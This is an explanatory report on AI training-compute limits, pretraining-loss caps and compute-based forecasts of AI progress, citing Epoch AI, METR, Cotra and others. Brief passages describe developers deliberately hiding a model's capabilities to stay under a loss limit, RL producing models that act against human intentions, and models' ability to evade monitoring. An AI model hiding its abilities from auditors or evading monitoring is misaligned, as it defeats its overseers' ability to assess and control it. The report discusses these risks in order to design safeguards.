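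A limit of 10^23 FLOP would prevent RL on the scale of 2026, but it would still allow large gains like those of the first reasoning models. By the estimate in an earlier section, RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, one-sixteenth of the limit, and greatly improved the model at mathematics. Nvidia's RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra took up to 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so it might have exceeded the limit.

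Anthropic's disclosure also unsettled people who had hoped to enforce agreements by monitoring large groups of chips. backslashN called it bad news for Plan A, a proposal to publish better training methods on the theory that inspectors could watch every site large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than expected, smaller, unmonitored sites become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier and a pause would have to be shorter.

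Vladimir Nesov replied that the danger depends on how much compute the worrying capabilities take. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since improved threefold, a rival would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. Both FLOP figures are Nesov's guesses, and the amount a rival needs would keep falling as methods improve.

### Limiting pretraining loss

A limit on results would avoid this problem, because developers could not get around it with better algorithms. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI, such as finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

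Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732. If loss kept falling at the rate METR measured for 2026, about 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the slower rate of earlier years, reaching those losses would take about one and a half to two and a half years.

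Davidmanheim objects that losses per token are not comparable between companies. Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, so each token is easier to predict. Suppose one company's model divides a passage into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.75, and another's divides it into 1,950 tokens with an average loss of 0.50. Both have a total loss of 975 and predict the passage equally well, but a minimum allowed loss of 0.70 per token would stop only the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes the difference if both companies use the same test text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could create a shared test fairly easily.

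Cheating would be harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues of the AI Futures Project point out that a very capable model could never write the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, because it would give zero probability to something that occurs in the test. A subtler version would also work. If a model gave one token in every thousand a probability of around 10^−22, its average loss would rise by about 0.05, roughly the gap between OpenAI's best model and 0.68. Auditors would have to inspect the training method and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to uncover abilities the company had hidden. Some cases would be unclear, such as when a company had good reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once.

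Anthropic's main objections concern RL. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but argued that a limit on loss alone would miss progress after pretraining. Such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 is more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss gives a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

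Kaplan also worries that developers barred from better pretraining would put more effort into RL, which may be more likely to produce models that act against human intentions, 凤凰网科技 reports. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A pretraining limit meant to make AI safer could therefore push developers towards the riskier stage of training. The strength of this effect is uncertain, because developers have been expanding RL quickly without any such limit.

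Larsen and colleagues accept that existing pretrained models may be good enough for RL to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build stronger systems despite the limit. They also warn that companies would discover methods they didn't use while the limit held, and that a company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could then advance very quickly. Lorica also notes that companies would have an incentive to improve training methods while they waited.

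They still support the proposal. They think the gap around RL is a reason to add further limits, and that even a temporary delay is worthwhile unless the later catch-up does more harm than the extra time did good. They would support the proposal more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods.

Alongside loss, Kaplan would measure the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working within the companies would check the results, since the strongest models are often unreleased. Dario Amodei has proposed a related rule requiring companies to wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. In late November, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by six weeks.

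## What happens to forecasts that extrapolate training compute?

Reasoning models have made forecasts based on training compute less reliable over a few years, but they make little difference to forecasts that span decades. In 2024, AI capabilities began improving faster even though the strongest models used little more training compute than before. Some researchers then expected progress to slow once RL used as much compute as pretraining, but by late 2026 there was no clear sign of this. Newer forecasts are based on all the compute a developer uses for research and training. They imply that progress will slow when growth in that total slows, which could happen within a few years.

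### From compute to a date

A forecast that extrapolates training compute combines estimates of how much compute developers will be able to use each year and how much a given level of capability requires. The predicted date is the year when the available compute reaches the required amount.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* makes the first kind of estimate by examining physical limits such as electric power and chip production. It concludes that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP will probably be possible by 2030, and that developers will run short of power before anything else. Such a run would use 10,000 times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. If training compute grew fourfold each year from GPT-4's release, it would reach that level in late 2029.

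The required compute is harder to estimate, because nobody has built the system. Early forecasters used the human brain as a guide. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that in 1988 Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, based on the number of operations the brain performs each second. In 1999 Moravec moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s.

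Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the compute needed to train such a system, not just to run it. (TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.) For models similar to existing neural networks, Cotra used this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses per second of its own experience. H is the effective horizon, roughly the number of seconds before the model gets feedback on its performance. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs.

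Cotra's central estimate for F was 10^16 FLOP, ten times the estimate for the brain. For P it was 3 × 10^14 parameters, which would call for roughly 10^13 examples. If feedback comes every 100 seconds, the formula gives

10^16 × 10^2 × 10^13 = 10^31 FLOP

If feedback takes a billion seconds, or about 32 years, the result is 10^38 FLOP. Cotra's own medians ran from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP depending on the feedback horizon, the largest source of uncertainty. Cotra combined these with other estimates, such as the compute of all animal brains over the course of evolution, then projected chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress to reach a median date of about 2050.

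### Why Cotra's date now looks late

Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast went wrong mainly by underestimating algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares the forecast's assumptions with later data. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, with algorithms improving by only about 30% a year. Effective compute grew about 10.7 times a year, because physical compute grew 3.6 times and algorithms became three times as efficient. (The two 3.6 figures match by coincidence.)

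That assumption came mainly from a study of image-recognition models, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months. Cotra lowered the rate further, reasoning that researchers would find it harder to improve efficiency at a task no model could yet do. Later research instead found faster gains on hard tasks than on easy ones. Cotra had warned that this part of the forecasting model had received the least attention.

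These forecasts depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. Effective compute takes about 22 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude if it multiplies by 3.6 each year, and about 12 years if it multiplies by 10.7. When John Crox put the newer growth rates into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, the model's median date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2043 to 2030.

### The step that reasoning models change

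Reasoning models mainly affect the conversion from compute to capability. Cotra's formula can accommodate RL, since a long horizon describes a model whose reward comes after a long delay. But a forecaster who tracks only pretraining leaves out the compute used for RL, and one who counts it may still not know that a small amount can bring a large gain. The formula also has no term for how long the finished model thinks about each task.

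Astral Codex Ten considers the change in 2024 too small to explain much of Cotra's error. Ho and Berg's early estimate supports this. It put the gain from reasoning at about one order of magnitude of pretraining compute, which is about a year of growth in effective compute at 10.7 times a year. A year matters little in a forecast whose compute requirements range over seven orders of magnitude, but it was most of the period covered by a forecast made in early 2024 about the models of 2025.

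### The acceleration of 2024

Extrapolating from the training compute of the strongest models would have suggested slow progress after GPT-4, but Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising almost twice as fast around April 2024. The fitted rate rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, an increase of about 85%, although the headline figure is 90%.

Growth in METR's time horizon sped up less, by 40% from October 2024. If the horizon had been doubling every seven months, it would then double every five.

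To date the change in the ECI, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a new record. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint:

ECI = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here t is the date and τ is the breakpoint. The slope is b before the breakpoint and b + c after it. A program tried 5,000 dates for τ and kept the one that gave the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The bent line fitted better than a straight line, even after a penalty for its extra parameters.

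The estimates are very uncertain because they rest on seventeen data points. When the researchers repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, the 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the breakpoint ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

That second interval ends before OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, which might seem to rule them out as the cause. But the formula forces the two lines to meet, so it can misdate a sudden jump. Suppose that reasoning models raised the best score by 3 points at once in mid-September and that the score then grew at the faster rate. Extended backwards, the new line would cross the old one

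3 / (15.5 − 8.3) ≈ 0.42 years

earlier, in mid-April. The real jump was probably at least that large. In Epoch AI's later data, the record rose from 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June to 136.6 for o1-mini in September.

A follow-up, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), allowed for such jumps. It compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. The researchers fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the test. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

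Several other curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, so the data do not establish whether progress changed pace once or has been accelerating smoothly. This matters for forecasts because, if progress has been accelerating smoothly, it would continue to speed up.

The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused RL on such conditions, but it also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate emphasize programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and RL works best, so progress in other subjects may have sped up less.

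### Why the timing does not settle the cause

Even if the acceleration began exactly when reasoning models arrived, it could have had causes other than RL. Within a few months, developers expanded RL, gave models more compute for each answer and had them write out their reasoning.

The slower trend for non-reasoning models is also a poor guide to what would have happened without reasoning. On Epoch AI's figures, the best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year, compared with 14 for reasoning models. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, set the last record in the non-reasoning series. By then developers were putting much of their effort into reasoning, and without that option they would probably have put more into ordinary models. GPT-4o and o3 provide stronger evidence that training after pretraining mattered, because they have nearly the same pretraining loss but very different scores.

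A forecaster can use the faster trend without knowing its cause. GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.6 in April 2024. From there, the best score would have reached about 146 by June 2026 at the old rate of 8.3 points a year, or about 161 at the new rate of 15.5. Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162.5. In November 2026, Epoch AI still put the rate at 14 points a year.

### How quickly RL could use up the budget

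Some of the acceleration may have depended on cheap increases in RL compute that developers could make only once. Suppose that RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, while pretraining stays the same. The last column shows a training budget that grows fivefold a year, the rate for the largest language models since 2020. All amounts are relative to pretraining:

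| Months | RL compute | Total training compute | Available budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 10 | 11 | 5.1 |

RL compute grows a hundredfold in the first eight months, and the total still fits within the budget. The total exceeds the budget during the tenth month, and after that RL can grow only as fast as the budget allows. If RL uses everything left after pretraining, it reaches about 4 after one year and 24 after two. That is about 400-fold growth in the first year and sixfold growth in the second.

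If each tenfold increase in RL compute brought the same improvement, the second year would bring about 30% as much improvement as the first (log₁₀ 6 / log₁₀ 400). Starting RL at a smaller share of pretraining compute would only delay the slowdown. If it started at 0.1%, total compute would exceed the budget in the sixteenth month.

### Josh You's prediction of a slowdown

In May 2025, a month after OpenAI released o3, Josh You of Epoch AI argued that RL compute would reach the scale of the largest training runs perhaps within a year if developers kept increasing it tenfold every three to five months. Its growth would then slow to about fourfold a year, the same rate as total training compute, and progress in reasoning models might slow as well.

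Josh You was cautious about both the timing and the effect. RL could stall earlier if developers ran out of suitable problems, and the experiments needed to make it work might cost far more than the final run. But better data and algorithms might have caused most of the progress so far, and if so, slower growth in compute would matter less. He thought it very likely that models could improve beyond o3.

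The prediction about compute has been fairly accurate where there is evidence. Two months later, xAI reported using as much compute for RL as for pretraining on Grok 4, and by 2026 Cursor was using several times as much compute after pretraining as during it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published enough to show when RL compute matched pretraining compute in their own models, or whether its growth then slowed.

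The possible slowdown in capability is easier to check. These rates come from the record scores in Epoch AI's data:

| Period | First and last record | Points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to April 2025 | o1-mini to o3 | 10.4 | 17.6 |
| April to December 2025 | o3 to GPT-5.2 Pro | 8.0 | 12.2 |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro to Claude Fable 5 | 7.4 | 15.0 |

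Progress may have slowed after o3, as You suggested, but if so it soon recovered. Most of these scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, so the differences between periods could also be noise. The scores show no drop as large as the arithmetic above would produce if RL compute were the only source of progress. OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling much faster in early 2026, so better pretraining may have replaced some of the gains that RL no longer supplied.

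### Epoch AI's prediction for GPT-6

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 had used less. It reasoned that once post-training made up a large part of training compute, tripling post-training would nearly triple the total, so OpenAI would have to return to larger training runs. Epoch AI also noted that a shortage of pretraining text or RL tasks could keep the run smaller.

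GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop when experiments are included. Epoch AI used projections in which OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A forecast based on R&D compute would have shown continued growth, while one based on final training runs showed a fall.

The prediction for GPT-6 remains unconfirmed because OpenAI has not published the model's training compute. Pretraining loss provides weak evidence. Under the 2020 scaling law, the drop in loss from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra would take about 17 times the compute. If algorithms improved threefold a year over the 21 months between the two releases, they would account for a factor of about 7, and GPT-6.2 Astra's training run would have been about 2.5 times as large as GPT-4.5's. If they improved fivefold a year,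 the two runs could have been the same size.

Epoch AI lists Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's trend implies that there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Many of the strongest models may not be among those counted, because Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP.

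### What Ord and Kokotajlo expected

Toby Ord predicted in late 2025 that growth in compute would contribute less to progress than before. He gave no figure for 2026, but his rule of thumb can be applied to the budget example. The rule is that increasing RL compute tenfold helps about as much as making answers three times longer. The contribution from RL compute would then drop sharply, from the equivalent of making answers 20 times longer in a year when it grows 400-fold to only about 2.4 times longer in a year when it grows sixfold.

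Daniel Kokotajlo expected the next thousandfold increase in RL compute to help at least as much as the last, but to take longer. A thousandfold increase takes one year if compute grows tenfold every four months, and 4.3 years if it grows fivefold a year. On either view, RL compute alone would have driven slower progress in 2026 than in the first year of reasoning models.

The steady rise in the ECI fits Kokotajlo's expectation of continued gains better, but it does not refute Ord, whose main claim was about compute's contribution, not the overall pace. Better algorithms, better pretraining and longer runs could all have made up the difference. To decide between the two views, outsiders would need to know how much RL compute the leading developers added in 2026 and what their models gained from it.

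Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project had a more detailed forecast by December 2025. Instead of anchoring the required compute to the brain, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* extrapolates METR's time horizons to the point where AI could do all of a developer's coding. It then adjusts the trend for three effects:

- Growth in compute and other inputs may slow, which bends the trend down.
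- AI may speed up AI research, which bends it up.
- Each doubling of the time horizon may become easier than the last, which also bends it up.

In most of the model's simulations, better software contributes more to progress than extra compute does. The new model puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's April 2025 forecast did, largely because it assumes that AI will speed up research less before then. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, gave a personal median of mid-2032, with a 10% chance of a date before mid-2027 and a 10% chance of one after 2085.

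The group thought it reasonable to extend the time-horizon trend for at least the next few years, so it too would have predicted no general slowdown in 2026. Because the range of dates is so wide, one year of steady progress is weak evidence for or against the model.

### Tying time horizons to R&D compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived a simpler rule, which links growth in time horizons to growth in R&D compute. They assumed that the time horizon, Y, depends on effective training compute:

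Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute and A is the multiplier from better algorithms. They also assumed that progress in algorithms depends on E, the compute used for experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. More compute therefore lengthens time horizons in two ways, through larger training runs and through more experiments.

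If training and experiments keep the same shares of R&D compute, and Y follows a power law, the result is

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of R&D compute

The growth rates here are logarithmic and c is a constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. A doubling that took 7 months would then take 14.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, because each family comes in several sizes trained with similar methods. On logarithmic scales, a single slope for both families explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within families, and 95% after they corrected for how well each model's size was balanced with its training data. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute would multiply the time horizon by about 2.8. Most of these time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks,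 and the curve flattened somewhat among the largest models.

The forecast is based on OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported by The Information. In these projections, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A model that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. The delays are longer for longer tasks and higher reliability because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows.

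The size of the delay depends on several assumptions:

- If human researchers also drive algorithmic progress, and their numbers keep growing, halving compute growth would reduce time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.
- If returns to compute diminish, as the flattening suggests they might, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.
- If AI systems can improve algorithms quickly without more compute for experiments, the rule no longer holds, and progress could speed up even as compute slows.

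This approach avoids a weakness of pretraining forecasts, because moving chips from pretraining to RL does not lower total R&D compute. But the rule does not explain the 2024 acceleration. It is based on the observation that compute and time horizons both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, whereas Epoch AI found that growth in time horizons sped up during that period. Either c rose when reasoning models arrived, or something other than R&D compute caused the change. A forecaster who treats c as fixed would miss another such change.

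For 2026, the rule predicted no delay, because OpenAI expected its compute to keep growing. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 137 minutes in August 2025. A year later, the best models would reach about 7.5 hours if the time horizon doubled every seven months, or about 12 hours if it doubled every five. METR's measurements are barely precise enough to distinguish these two rates. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 4.8 hours, with an interval from 1.8 to 20 hours.

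### When compute growth might slow

The leading developers' compute was still growing quickly in 2026. According to a November summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute was rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Growth at this pace is possible partly because OpenAI and Anthropic can take a larger share of the world's chips. In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI illustrated how long that could last. If the two companies together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, they would hold about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as chip production. To keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its spending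 every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Josh You thought this feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

In You's view, progress was unlikely to stop at that point, and the rule from Whitfill and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much it might slow. In their data for OpenAI, compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. If a developer's compute grew only at that rate, its time horizons would double about every nine months instead of every seven. If spending on chips stopped rising, compute would eventually grow only as fast as chips improve, by 49% a year, and time horizons would double about every 21 months.
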